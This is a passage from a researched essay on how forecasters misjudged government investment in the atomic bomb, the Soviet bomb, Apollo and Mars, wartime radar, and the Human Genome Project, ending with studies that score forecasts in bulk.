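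Germany is a less clear comparison because its scientists also had technical problems. It was the first country with a military office devoted to fission, but Wellerstein (2013) points out in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* that it never gave its researchers the money or workers for a real production programme. Its physicists also measured graphite wrongly and rejected it for reactors, which left them dependent on scarce heavy water. They seem never to have considered a bomb that used fast neutrons. Japan had about a hundred researchers on the problem but little uranium, and shortages of every kind prevented it from keeping the work a high priority.

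Histories of the war often report that German and Japanese scientists concluded that nobody could finish a bomb before the fighting ended. They would have been right about their own countries but wrong about the United States, and they could have made that mistake without any error in physics if they reasoned from German or Japanese resources. The small size of both programmes does not prove that they reasoned this way, since wartime shortages could also explain it. In *Heisenberg, Bohr and the atomic bomb*, Teller inferred from a mistake by Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist, that Heisenberg never seriously worked on a bomb, but this is a rival's guess about Heisenberg's effort and does not establish what Heisenberg expected.

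The Allies made a clearer error about German investment. In December 1942 Bush thought it entirely possible that the Germans were six months or a year ahead, though he admitted that such comparisons were almost pure speculation. He knew they had started early and were collecting heavy water from Norway, but he could not tell how little they were spending. Germany never mobilised as the Allies feared, but that fear helped to bring about the American mobilisation.

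### Predicting the Soviet bomb

After Hiroshima, American officials knew how to build an atomic bomb, what it had cost and how long it had taken, and they had only one likely rival. Their forecasts of the Soviet bomb are therefore the cleanest test in this history of whether people can predict a country's commitment to a technology. *How Long Until Armageddon?*, an essay by Gordin, a historian of the Soviet programme, collects the main forecasts. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

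| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Too late by |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Groves, to the War Department | About 10 years | 6 years |
| October 1945 | Groves, to the House of Representatives | 5 to 20 years | 1 to 16 years |
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | 6 years | 2 years |
| November 1945 | Groves, to the Senate | 15 to 20 years | 11 to 16 years |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 5 years | About 2 years |
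| September 1948 | Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | Probably mid-1953 | Almost 4 years |

Everyone in the table expected the bomb later than it came. In 1945, Senator Arthur Vandenberg at first erred in the other direction, thinking that two years might be enough, but he soon changed his estimate to five. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the American bomb, wrote in 1948 that the Soviet Union would not succeed "for a long time to come".

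Groves knew more than anyone about the industrial side of the work, and he made the worst forecasts. He attached different conditions to each of his three estimates. In September he allowed three years for the science and then five for the industrial problems if the Soviets made a major effort, or seven to ten with normal peacetime emphasis. In October he told the House that the difference between 5 and 20 years would "depend entirely on how 'all-out' they made their efforts" and on how far they neglected security. He gave his longest estimate in November, assuming that the Soviets would work in complete secrecy.

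In his October testimony, Groves came close to stating explicitly how his forecast depended on investment. He thought the same task could take four times as long in one country as in another, depending on how hard its government tried. If doubling the speed requires four times the yearly spending, as in the earlier illustration with λ at 0.5, his range covers a sixteenfold difference in yearly spending. His estimate for an all-out effort was only a year too late, so he judged the difficulty quite well. He went wrong by expecting the Soviet effort to be nearer the low end of that range.

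Gordin explains that error by pointing to Joseph Stalin. Groves had concluded that the ruined Soviet economy could not build a nuclear industry under normal circumstances, but Stalin could withhold resources from civilians, send prospectors across Central Asia and take whole factories from occupied Europe, all while keeping a large army mobilised. The obstacles that Groves had foreseen were real, and Gordin thinks they slowed the Soviet project more than anything else did. Stalin overcame them by committing more resources than the forecasters had thought possible.

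This also explains why the physicists did better with less information. They thought of the bomb mainly as a physics problem, knew that their Soviet colleagues were good at physics, and paid too little attention to the factories. Stalin then pushed the industrial work so fast that this neglect hardly mattered. The physicists deserve only partial credit for their shorter estimates, although Bethe and Seitz did list a country's incentives among the things a forecaster should consider.

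### Spies, uranium and the meaning of "five years"

Espionage is the strongest alternative to Gordin's explanation. Soviet agents had been sending home details of the British and American work since 1941. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, gave them a very detailed account of the plutonium bomb in October 1945. None of the forecasts took this into account, and Groves seems not to have considered it even though he knew more about the spying than the other forecasters did. Stolen designs leave less to discover, but they do not show that a government is spending more on factories, so any forecasting error they caused was closer to an error about technical difficulty than one about investment.

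Ord gives one to two years as the usual estimate of the time the spies saved. Without them, the Soviet test might have come between the summer of 1950 and the summer of 1951. That would have made Szilard, Bethe and Seitz almost exactly right, so espionage alone could account for their error. The CIA's estimate would still have been roughly two to three years too late, and Groves's ten years would have been four or five years too long, so espionage cannot account for those errors and Gordin's case still holds for them.

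Groves had secretly organised the purchase of 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, mostly from the Belgian Congo, and the resulting shortage delayed the Soviet programme. On its own, the shortage should have led less well-informed people to forecast a Soviet bomb too early. Their forecasts were still too late, which suggests that something else sped the project up by more than the shortage slowed it down.

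Groves did, however, make a technical mistake in thinking that uranium was rare. Most people thought so, because few had looked for it when it was used mainly as a yellow pigment. It turned out to be fairly plentiful. The Soviets also found a stock in defeated Germany, and the head of their programme believed this brought forward their first plutonium reactor by about a year. Part of Groves's error therefore came from geology and luck. But someone still had to search Central Asia and seize the German stock, and a government with other priorities might have done neither.

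Gordin's account lacks the kind of spending figures available for the Manhattan Project. He gives no figure for Soviet spending, and the forecasters left none for what they expected it to be. Groves misjudged the Soviet effort, but we cannot say by how much. His public reasons also included a low opinion of Soviet engineers and scientists. That opinion concerned what they could do with a given budget, and we cannot now neatly separate it from his judgement about the budget itself.

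Vague wording makes some of the forecasts harder to score. Having the bomb might mean understanding the design, running a reactor, carrying out a test, building a stockpile or being able to reach American cities. A single test did not refute a forecast that meant a large stockpile. Gordin notes that people who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949, and that they gave the same estimate for different and sometimes contradictory reasons.

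In September 1948, three years after Hiroshima, CIA analysts forecast a precisely defined event, the first Soviet test explosion of an atomic bomb. They gave mid-1950 as the earliest date and mid-1953, almost five years away, as the probable one. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, eleven months after the forecast.

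## Apollo and the Mars landings that never came

American forecasters were wrong about the Soviet bomb partly because they could not tell how much Stalin would pay for it. Space planners made similar mistakes about their own government. Before 1961, they expected modest budgets and no Moon landing until the 1970s. Once the money arrived in the 1960s, many expected it to continue and predicted lunar bases and crewed Mars landings that have still not happened.

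### Forecasts of a Moon landing before 1961

The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) wrote its first long-range plan when it was just over a year old. NASA (1959) expected to put an astronaut in orbit in 1961 or 1962, and to begin launches leading to a flight around the Moon between 1965 and 1967. It listed "manned flight to the moon" under "beyond 1970". The planners noted that more money would speed progress, mainly by making engineers more certain to finish essential work on time, and that much less money would greatly slow progress.

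In March 1960, NASA's head, T. Keith Glennan, told a Senate committee that its ten-year programme would cost $12 billion to $15 billion in all, according to Astronautix's *NASA's Ten-Year Plan presented to Congress*. Logsdon relates in *The Evolution of U.S. Space Policy and Plans* that by the end of the year NASA expected its yearly budget to rise gradually, without a surge, to $2.5 billion during the decade.

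Other groups made their own estimates. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on 20 July 1969, so all of them can be checked:

| Date | Forecaster | First landing | Money assumed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1958 | US Air Force missile division | End of 1965 | $1.5 billion | 3.5 years too early |
| December 1959 | NASA | Beyond 1970 | $12 billion to $15 billion over ten years | At least 17 months too late |
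| December 1960 | President's science advisers | About 1975 | $33.5 billion to $46 billion | About 6 years too late |
| Spring 1961 | NASA, advising Kennedy | 1967 | Whatever the work required | About 2 years too early |

The Air Force made a technical error. General Schriever's staff thought they could reach the Moon for $1.5 billion, but by mid-1965 NASA had received more than ten times that amount and was still four years from a landing. Logsdon's *Planning for a Lunar Journey* (1970) suggests the military plans were unrealistic because the services were trying to sell them. Schriever later recalled that his staff had no military argument for going to the Moon and wanted a goal that would speed up space technology.

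The science advisers erred in the other direction. The President's Science Advisory Committee's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Man-in-Space* (1960) assumed that a landing would need a new rocket, Nova, which would be about six times as heavy when empty as the Saturn rocket NASA was developing and would follow it by seven years. The panel considered assembling a spacecraft in Earth orbit from several smaller launches, but did not expect this to change the cost much.

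### Why Kennedy paid for it

Engineers already thought a Moon landing was possible. At a committee meeting in May 1959, George Low, who ran human spaceflight at NASA headquarters, argued for making it the agency's long-term goal, according to minutes published by NASA. The committee agreed in June. *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the Apollo programme, reports that studies that year "turned up no insurmountable obstacles". In October 1960 NASA hired three aerospace firms to study the mission, which it had already named Apollo.

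President Eisenhower saw the advisers' estimate in December 1960 and said that he "couldn't care less whether a man ever reached the moon". According to *Chariots for Apollo*, even Glennan wanted a clearer statement of the reasons for going before NASA spent the $15 billion he thought Apollo would cost.

Eisenhower had already faced one political shock in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. *Concept to Challenge* describes a public clamour for a response. Within about a year, the government had created NASA and approved Project Mercury, which was to put one American in orbit. But Eisenhower would compete only through projects that had some military, scientific or technological value of their own, and he did not think a race to the Moon was one of them.

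John F. Kennedy took office in January 1961 without a clear policy on space. In March NASA's new head, James Webb, asked him to accelerate the programme sharply, and Kennedy put off the decision until the autumn. On 12 April the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in orbit. Five days later Cuban exiles backed by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs, and the Cuban army defeated them within three days. On 20 April Kennedy asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson to find a space project with "dramatic results in which we could win".

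NASA and the Defense Department replied on 8 May. They admitted that a lunar programme might make little sense on scientific, commercial or military grounds, but argued that it would raise national prestige. They recommended going although they were not sure of beating the Soviets. Kennedy accepted the recommendation on 10 May and announced the goal to Congress on 25 May. An early draft of his speech named 1967, NASA's original target date according to *The NASA Position*, but his advisers persuaded him to allow for delays and say "before this decade is out".

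Kennedy changed his mind about a Moon landing in about six weeks, though no engineering result during that time made one look much easier. Gagarin had shown that a person could survive in orbit, but NASA had already expected this and was preparing its own crewed orbital flight. Gagarin's flight mattered mainly because it made success more valuable to Kennedy, which is enough to justify a much larger programme under Scherer's rule. The Bay of Pigs probably added to Kennedy's wish for a victory, but we can't tell by how much from the order of events.

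### How much the money changed the date

Congress quickly added more than half a billion dollars to NASA's budget, and larger increases followed. Fiscal years then ran from July to June, so fiscal 1969 ended three weeks before the landing:

| Fiscal year | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 | 1964 | 1965 | 1966 | 1967 | 1968 | 1969 | 1970 | 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA budget ($ billion) | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 |

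NASA's funding peaked at $5.25 billion in fiscal 1965, twice what the agency had planned for and about 0.7 per cent of that year's national output. At the height of the work, NASA and its contractors employed roughly 400,000 people, most of them at the contractors. This was more than three times the Manhattan Project's peak workforce.

NASA received about $36 billion from 1961 to 1969. If it had needed the same total to reach the Moon, but its budget had climbed steadily to $2.5 billion in 1970 and stayed there, it would have reached that total in late 1977, more than eight years after the actual landing. This estimate is rough because NASA also spent money on satellites and planetary probes, and a slower programme might have been cheaper. But it suggests that "beyond 1970" was a sensible forecast for the budget the forecasters expected, and that their error was almost entirely about investment.

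The science advisers were wrong partly about technical difficulty and partly about investment. Their estimate for human spaceflight alone started at $33.5 billion, nearly as much as NASA received for everything, so they had overestimated the difficulty. NASA never built Nova. Instead, it left the main spacecraft in orbit around the Moon and sent down a small lander, which saved so much weight that a single Saturn V could launch the whole mission. Some of the delay the panel predicted came from its assumption that Nova's development would start years after Saturn's. A sponsor in a hurry could have shortened that gap by paying for both at once.

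NASA's 1967 date was close but two years too early, even with the money. The miss looks mainly technical, since a fire in an Apollo capsule killed three astronauts in January 1967 and delayed the first crewed flight. Kennedy could have spent more, however. In November 1962 the head of the Apollo programme, Brainerd Holmes, wanted extra funds to bring the landing forward, but Webb argued that this would hurt the rest of the space programme, and Kennedy agreed with Webb.

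### Forecasts that assumed the spending would last

Political support began to weaken long before the landing. The space race seemed less urgent after the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba in late 1962 and agreed with the United States on a limited nuclear test ban the next year. Vannevar Bush, the wartime research chief, wrote to Webb in April 1963 that the programme cost more than the country could afford. In September Kennedy proposed making Apollo a joint project with the Soviets. His assassination in November ended any chance of the government giving up the race, according to Logsdon, but President Johnson approved no major programme to follow Apollo.

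Meanwhile, experts were forecasting as if the expansion would continue. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of questions separately and see a summary of the group's replies between rounds. The 82 participants worked in six panels, one of them on space. The combined forecasts were that by 1984 there would be a permanent base on the Moon and people would have flown past Mars and Venus. By 2000, people would have landed on Mars, and workers or machines would be making rocket propellant on the Moon. The median date for the propellant was 1990, though a quarter of the panel put it at 2020 or later.

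The space panel disagreed remarkably little about events due within 15 years. Gordon and Helmer thought this was because the specialists expected the programme to keep to a firm timetable. In *From Mercury to Mars*, written while Apollo was under way, the NASA engineers Faget and Purser also expected each programme to lay the groundwork for the next, ending with flights to other planets. This was reasonable as engineering, but each step needed a government willing to pay for it.

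Another panel in the same study, which forecast new weapons, handled funding better by giving one date for normal development and another for a crash programme. For more than half of the weapons, its members thought a crash programme would cut the wait by at least half. They then gave a single date that allowed for their guess about whether the government would start one. Precision, measured by how closely the members agreed, fell by a median of 30 per cent. Gordon and Helmer attributed the drop to uncertainty about crash programmes. The published space forecasts give only one date for each event, so readers could not see what the space panel expected if budgets fell.

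General overconfidence about technology does not fully explain the failed space forecasts. Bauman (2020) reviewed the study for RAND in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* and found that many of its predictions had come true, including artificial organs and automatic translation. The population panel had been too cautious, expecting 8 billion people by 2100, which the world had almost reached by 2020.

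### The 1969 plan for Mars

Webb foresaw the cuts. In August 1966 he told Johnson that NASA had already begun the "liquidation of some of the capabilities we have built up". That summer, senior members of Johnson's own party had supported a proposed cut of $1 billion, and Webb had needed help from the Senate's Republican leader to defeat it. Two years later he ordered the first steps towards closing the Saturn V production line.

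President Nixon set up a Space Task Group in February 1969 to recommend what should follow Apollo. Vice President Spiro Agnew chaired it and wanted an "Apollo for the seventies". Thomas Paine, who ran NASA, asked the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun to add an early Mars mission to the agency's plans. On 4 August, two weeks after the Moon landing, NASA showed the group a schedule in which twelve people would leave for Mars in November 1981. Six of them would spend 30 to 60 days on the surface in late 1982.

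The schedule was as much a request for money as a forecast, and several people close to the decision doubted the money would come. Robert Seamans, a former NASA official who represented the Defense Department on the Space Task Group, warned that the programme might not be politically acceptable. The budget director opposed anything ambitious. In January an outside task force under the physicist Charles Townes had advised against committing to Mars or a large space station and suggested a budget of about $4 billion a year. White House aides made the Space Task Group remove the 1982 landing from its options before Nixon saw them. The group's final report, in September, proposed a landing by the end of the century but did not commit the government to anything.

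Nixon rejected even the least ambitious option in March 1970. His budget for fiscal 1971 cut NASA's funding by $402 million and ended production of the Saturn V. Officials later considered cancelling the last two Apollo missions, until the deputy budget director, Caspar Weinberger, persuaded Nixon to hold spending at $3.3 billion to $3.4 billion a year. In January 1972 Nixon approved the space shuttle, in a cheaper form than the fully reusable design NASA had wanted.

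Adjusted for inflation, NASA's 1971 budget was only about half the 1965 peak. It was worth roughly $2.4 billion in 1960 dollars, almost exactly what NASA had expected before Kennedy. The planners of 1959 had not foreseen the surge, but they had come close to predicting what the government would pay in normal times.

### Was Mars too hard anyway?

The budget may not fully explain why the Mars landings never came, because reaching Mars is much harder than reaching the Moon. In 1960 the President's Science Advisory Committee called even a flight to the vicinity of Mars or Venus an order of magnitude harder than landing on the Moon. It thought chemical rockets could not do it, and it expected serious difficulty keeping a crew alive and shielded from radiation for many months or years. The panel had overestimated the rocket needed for the Moon, so it could have been wrong about Mars too, but better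 rockets would not have removed the need to protect a crew on such a long journey.

A rough calculation shows how much the difficulty matters. Suppose that a Mars landing cost some multiple of the $36 billion that NASA received before the Moon landing, and that NASA spent its whole budget on Mars from July 1969. In 1965 dollars, the landing dates would be about:

| Cost of Mars compared with the Moon | At the 1965 budget ($5.25 billion a year) | At the 1971 budget ($2.6 billion a year) |
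|---|---|---|
| The same | 1976 | 1983 |
| 2 times | 1983 | 1997 |
| 5 times | 2004 | 2039 |
| 10 times | 2038 | 2108 |

These dates are optimistic, since NASA had other work to do and more money would not have shortened every test. Even by this estimate, the 1982 landing would have required peak spending for another 13 years and a Mars mission that cost less than twice as much as reaching the Moon. NASA would probably have missed that date even with all the money it wanted. The Delphi panel's forecast of a landing by 2000 was more plausible, because peak spending until then would have covered more than four times the cost of reaching the Moon.

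The table also understates what happened to the funding, because Nixon never started the Mars programme, whereas halving its budget would only have delayed it. His decision is enough to explain why nobody had landed by 2000, however hard a landing would have been, since engineers never got far enough for technical problems to stop them. The 1982 date probably rested on wrong assumptions about both funding and technical difficulty.

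The missing lunar base is better evidence that forecasters misjudged investment. By 1969 NASA had a rocket and spacecraft that could take people to the Moon, and supplies or rescue would have been about three days away. A permanent base would still have needed new living quarters and reliable life support, so 1984 might have been too early. But the government closed the Saturn V production line before anyone had tried to build a base.

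## Radar and the Human Genome Project as mixed cases

Kennedy's decision to go to the Moon and Nixon's refusal to go on to Mars are fairly easy to interpret because the budget changed sharply while the engineering hardly did. Wartime radar and the Human Genome Project are harder to interpret because new techniques and large sums of money arrived together. Both have a reputation for growing faster than anyone expected. But radar has hardly any forecasts to compare with the outcome, and the genome project had a detailed plan that turned out to be roughly right.

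### The magnetron and the Radiation Laboratory

A radar set sends out short pulses of radio waves and times their echoes to measure the distance to a ship or aircraft. Finding the direction accurately takes a narrow beam, and for an antenna of a given size, the beam's width is proportional to the wavelength. Many sets at the start of the Second World War used a wavelength of about a metre and a half. Waves of ten centimetres would make the beam fifteen times narrower, or allow an antenna small enough for a fighter aircraft, but nobody could generate them with enough power. The US Army's Signal Corps tried very short waves in the early 1930s, but its engineers could detect ships only out to 3,000 feet, and by 1936 they had abandoned them for longer waves.

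In February 1940 John Randall and Harry Boot, physicists at the University of Birmingham, built a cavity magnetron that solved the problem. In this tube, electrons circling in a magnetic field excite powerful microwaves in hollows cut into a metal block. American engineers later measured its output at about 15 kilowatts at a wavelength of ten centimetres, compared with about one watt from the best American tube.

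The US government set up a committee on microwaves in July 1940, two months before its members saw a magnetron. *Radar*, an official 1945 report by the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy, calls the committee's subject at that point "speculative in the extreme". Baxter (1968), in *Scientists Against Time*, the official history of the wartime research agency, writes that a group from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked on microwave detection that summer but got stuck because it lacked a suitable tube. In September a British mission led by the scientist Henry Tizard arrived to exchange military secrets and brought a magnetron. Brittain writes that the British had hesitated to reveal the design because they feared German intelligence would get hold of it. On 25 October the Americans approved $455,000 for a new laboratory at MIT, the Radiation Laboratory, to build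 radar around the magnetron.

The laboratory had about 30 physicists by mid-December. They picked up their first echoes, from the Boston skyline, on 4 January 1941, and flew a set in a bomber in March. By August 1945 the staff had grown to 3,897, including 1,189 scientists and engineers. By then MIT had received $106.8 million in wartime research contracts, nearly all for radar. That total is more than 200 times the first contract. Baxter describes finding and keeping enough scientists as the research agency's hardest administrative problem, so money was not the only limit on growth.

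Research was a small part of what the country spent on radar. Baxter puts the budget of the agency's radar division at $141 million and the equipment delivered to the armed forces by July 1945 at $3 billion, while the Joint Board puts the equipment at $2.7 billion. By either count, radar cost more than the Manhattan Project, and the division's research came to about a twentieth of the value of the equipment. Most of the money therefore paid for thousands of sets and had little to do with when the first one worked. The rooftop set in Cambridge detected Boston ten weeks after the first contract.

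### Radar without a forecast

Nobody made a well-known forecast in 1939 or 1940 of how many people, sets or dollars American radar would take. Army and Navy officers wrongly expected to learn little from the British, but their mistake was about technology rather than budgets. James Conant, the president of Harvard, visited London in early 1941 and urged Americans to "take the long gamble" on research that would pay off only in a war of four years or more. He was advising the government on what to fund, and he did not predict how much it would spend. The physicists at the Radiation Laboratory made one precise forecast, that they would have a set working by early January. They beat that deadline by two days, but the forecast covered only a few weeks of work by a few dozen people.

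Radar is therefore weak evidence that forecasters underestimate mobilisation, even though the industry's growth would probably have astonished most people in 1939. It hardly existed before 1940 and delivered nearly $3 billion of equipment within five years.

The timing gives some support to the objection that money follows feasibility, since the Radiation Laboratory got its first contract within weeks of the magnetron's arrival. But Roosevelt had approved the research agency in June, as France was falling, when nobody in America knew that such a tube existed. The war had therefore already created a willing sponsor when the magnetron gave it a project worth funding.

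The earlier development of radar shows more clearly how urgency can change a schedule. American, British, French and German scientists thought of detecting aircraft with radio pulses at about the same time in the 1930s. Britain ran its first experiments in 1935, decided that December to build five coastal stations, and had them all working by March 1938. The US Navy also got its first money specifically for radar in 1935, $100,000, but did not order production sets until October 1939, when it ordered six. The Joint Board attributes Britain's faster pace to the threat of air attack. The comparison is rough because coastal stations and shipboard sets are different products, but differences in what the scientists knew can't easily explain a gap of almost four years between the two orders.

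### Why Germany cut back centimetre waves

Germany entered the war with excellent radar at longer wavelengths, and one of its engineers, Hans Hollmann, had filed a patent on a multi-cavity magnetron in 1935. But by most accounts, Germany cut back its research on centimetre waves early in the war, and Telefunken, a leading German radar company, had largely abandoned it by the end of 1942. Histories generally give two reasons. German engineers doubted that such short waves would produce useful echoes or that tubes could generate them with enough power, and the country's leaders, expecting a short war, favoured work that would reach the front within months.

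The engineers' doubts were reasonable by the standards of the 1930s, since the US Signal Corps had reached much the same conclusion in 1936. But the British Admiralty treated the lack of a powerful tube as a reason to fund a search for one, and sponsored the Birmingham group after researchers on airborne radar explained why they needed shorter waves. Germany's cutback was thus a technical judgement that its leaders' priorities made easier to accept, though we cannot tell from the surviving accounts exactly how much each mattered.

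The technical doubts ended in February 1943, when a British bomber carrying a magnetron radar crashed near Rotterdam. The German authorities told Telefunken to build six copies. By September, German crews had a receiver that warned them of the British radar, but the first German night-fighter radar to use a magnetron arrived only in April 1945, and about 25 sets saw service.

The 26-month delay alone does not prove that Germany gave the work too few resources, because the Americans had a working magnetron in September 1940 and still delivered no microwave set for operational use before 1942. The tiny number of German sets is stronger evidence, because by then the engineers had a working example and no longer needed persuading. But Germany was losing the war, and bombing and shortages would have limited production whatever priority its leaders gave to radar. Baxter judged that the United States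 used its scientists clumsily compared with Britain but far better than Germany did, though he was writing an official history for the winning side.

### The genome plan of 1988

The human genome is the complete set of human DNA, a chain of about 3 billion chemical units of four kinds. Sequencing means working out the order of the units. In 1988 the longest continuous stretch of human DNA that anyone had sequenced was 150,000 units, or 0.005 per cent of the genome.

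In *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988), a National Research Council committee recommended spending $200 million a year over three five-year periods, which is the source of the famous budget of $3 billion over 15 years. That budget is easy to confuse with the report's separate $3 billion estimate for sequencing the genome with the methods of 1987. A skilled worker using those methods could sequence at most 100,000 units a year, at a cost to the laboratory of about $100,000 a year, so the genome would take 30,000 person-years and $3 billion. The committee noted that nobody had yet sustained that pace, and that a more typical one would double both numbers.

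The committee wanted methods to improve fivefold from each period to the next on a constant budget, and it advised against building large sequencing centres until the technology was better. If the improvements came on time, the same yearly budget would accomplish about ten times as much over the 15 years as it would with the original methods. The committee aimed for a capacity of 1 billion units a year by 2000, and expected that without a special effort the full sequence would not arrive for "many decades, if ever".

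Critics of the Human Genome Project doubted both its schedule and the value of its result. In the mid-1980s the biologist David Baltimore estimated that sequencing the genome would take 100 years, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Notes from a Revolution*, and many colleagues agreed. According to The Scientist's *NAS Report*, he was still urging caution in a speech in February 1988, the month the National Research Council published its plan. He later helped to win support for the project. Others objected that only about 5 per cent of the genome carries instructions for proteins, and that a large project would take money from ordinary laboratories. In 1990 the biochemist Martin Rechsteiner wrote to researchers across the country asking them to protest, and he and the microbiologist Bernard Davis testified against the project in the Senate. Davis thought individual scientists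 would sequence the genome anyway in the course of their usual work.

The government initially funded the Human Genome Project well below the recommended level. It was spending about $30 million in 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$3-Billion Effort to Map Every Human Gene Sought*, and Time's *Science* column reported $53 million for fiscal 1989. Advisers to the Department of Energy, which had proposed the project before the National Institutes of Health (NIH) embraced it, wanted funding to grow to $200 million a year over five years. The project officially began in 1990 and was due to finish in 2005.

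### Celera and the race to finish

Large-scale sequencing of human DNA began only in 1996, when NIH gave six research centres $60 million over three years for a pilot study. BioCentury's *National Center for Human Genome Research other research news* (1996) reports that NIH expected the centres to sequence about 3 per cent of the genome in the first two years. At that pace the whole genome would have taken almost 70 years. The planned cost works out at a little over 40 cents per base pair, down from $1 to $2 in 1987, but finishing by 2005 would still have required a much larger operation. NIH intended to expand the work if the pilot succeeded, and kept 2005 as its target.

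In May 1998 a company that owned a leading maker of sequencing machines founded Celera, under the biologist Craig Venter, to sequence the genome privately. Venter said he could do it in about three years for roughly $300 million. The public laboratories were first dividing the genome into large pieces whose positions they knew, then sequencing each piece. Celera broke the entire genome into small fragments at random and used computers to work out how they fitted together. The 1988 committee had estimated that random sequencing required reading each stretch of DNA about ten times, compared with three times for more orderly methods. Random sequencing needed more work by machines but less preparation by people, so it became more attractive as the machines improved.

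The public project's funders responded quickly. The Wellcome Trust, a charity that paid for much of the British work, roughly doubled its support within days. The American agencies moved their target for the finished sequence from 2005 to 2003 and added an earlier, rougher "working draft". Celera and the public project announced their drafts together in June 2000, and the public project declared the sequence complete in April 2003.

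The two efforts were never fully separate. Celera used the public laboratories' data, which anyone could download, so its $300 million is not a fair measure of what the genome would have cost a company starting without that data. Issues in Science and Technology concludes that the initial sequence came out sooner and with more data than either side would have managed alone.

### Machines, money and the meaning of "finished"

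Faster machines probably did the most to bring the date forward. Earlier sequencers separated fragments of DNA in slabs of gel that technicians had to prepare and load. The new ones, which both sides used, drew samples automatically into very thin tubes called capillaries and needed far less labour. *Notes from a Revolution* credits them with producing the data for the first human sequence and estimates that the work would otherwise have taken many more years.

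Extra public money is a weaker explanation, at least over the whole project. American spending rose from about $87 million in fiscal 1990 to about $360 million in fiscal 2000, but after inflation it did not clearly pass the level recommended in 1988 until about 1998. The project cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, about a fifth less than the roughly $3.4 billion the committee had expected, and it spent slightly less per year. However, the money came late, when each dollar bought much more sequencing. The race with Celera helped to bring it in. A forecaster who looked only at total spending would miss the effect of this timing.

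The answer also depends on what counts as finished:

| Standard | Reached | Compared with the 2005 target |
|---|---|---|
| Working draft, covering about 90 per cent of the gene-rich regions with over 150,000 gaps | June 2000 | About 5 years early |
| "Finished" sequence, covering about 92 per cent of the whole genome with about 400 gaps | April 2003 | About 2 years early |
| Every chromosome except the Y, without gaps | 2022 | About 17 years late |

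The draft appears to have beaten the schedule mainly because the funders had created an easier milestone. The 2003 sequence was not the complete one the committee had described in 1988, because the machines could not handle long stretches of repeated DNA. But it was more accurate than the committee had asked for. The committee would accept one error in 1,000 units, while the 2003 standard was one in 10,000.

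The claim that the Human Genome Project finished two years early is open to argument. Congress first funded the project in fiscal 1988, so if its 15-year schedule is counted from then instead of from the official start, it finished on time in 2003.

### When money and technique advance together

Baltimore's estimate of 100 years was much longer than the committee's plan, and Issues in Science and Technology says it would have been about right if the technology had not improved after 1985. That is true only for a particular budget. At the committee's best rate for 1987, sequencing the genome would have cost $3 billion, so 100 years implies spending $30 million a year, about what the government spent on all its genome research in 1988. Baltimore may have reasoned differently, but anyone who used those numbers was forecasting funding as well as methods.

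The committee's figures allow a rough calculation of how much each contributed. Its plan set aside $120 million a year for researchers. Suppose that they had done nothing but sequence human DNA at the best rate of 1987, and that methods either stayed the same or improved fivefold after five years and again after ten:

| Yearly spending on sequencing | Methods of 1987 throughout | Two fivefold improvements |
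|---|---|---|
| $30 million | 100 years | 12.8 years |
| $120 million | 25 years | 9 years |

The larger budget and the better methods together cut the wait by 91 years. If the budget rises first, it accounts for 75 of those years, or 82 per cent. If the methods improve first, the budget accounts for only 3.8 years, or 4 per cent. The budget's share depends far more on the order here than in the earlier example of AI forecasts, because the technical gains are so large.

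The table also assumes that the fivefold improvements would have come at either budget. The committee thought the improvements would need a major effort, so it put technology first and bulk sequencing later. With $30 million a year, they might have come much more slowly, and the wait would then have been between 12.8 and 100 years. Some of them also came from private industry. *The Human Genome Project*, a history of federal policy from 1986 to 1990, goes further and describes new technical capacities as the reason the project existed.

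In radar, too, the magnetron and the resources spent on microwaves each multiplied the value of the other. If the Americans had spent $100 million on microwaves without the magnetron, they might have got only more of the weak sets that the Signal Corps had abandoned, unless the money had also bought a better tube. Germany after 1943 had the magnetron but not the resources, and fielded about 25 night-fighter sets.

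The 1988 genome committee wrote down both a yearly budget and the technical gains it was counting on, whereas nobody left a comparable record for radar. Readers could later see that spending on the genome had come in slightly below the plan, and that the project had still met its date because the machines improved.

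## What studies of many forecasts show

The atomic bomb, radar, Apollo and the Human Genome Project are famous because they succeeded, so they cannot show how often forecasters misjudge investment. Suppose planners make forecasts for 1,000 projects. Fifty get far more money than the planners expected, fifty lose their funding, and the other 900 get roughly what the planners assumed. In this example, nine in ten forecasts are about right on funding, and the errors are evenly split between too low and too high. But historians will write mostly about the fifty projects that got far more money, so their readers may conclude that forecasters nearly always underestimate funding.

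Several researchers have tried to avoid this selection problem by collecting forecasts without regard to how they turned out and then checking them all.

### Scoring forecasts in bulk

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel of eight judges rate the list. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, the judges graded each forecast on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" down to "What were they thinking?", and about 45 of the 100 had an average grade high enough to count as accurate. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of such predictions, so Muehlhauser considers them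 hugely overconfident.

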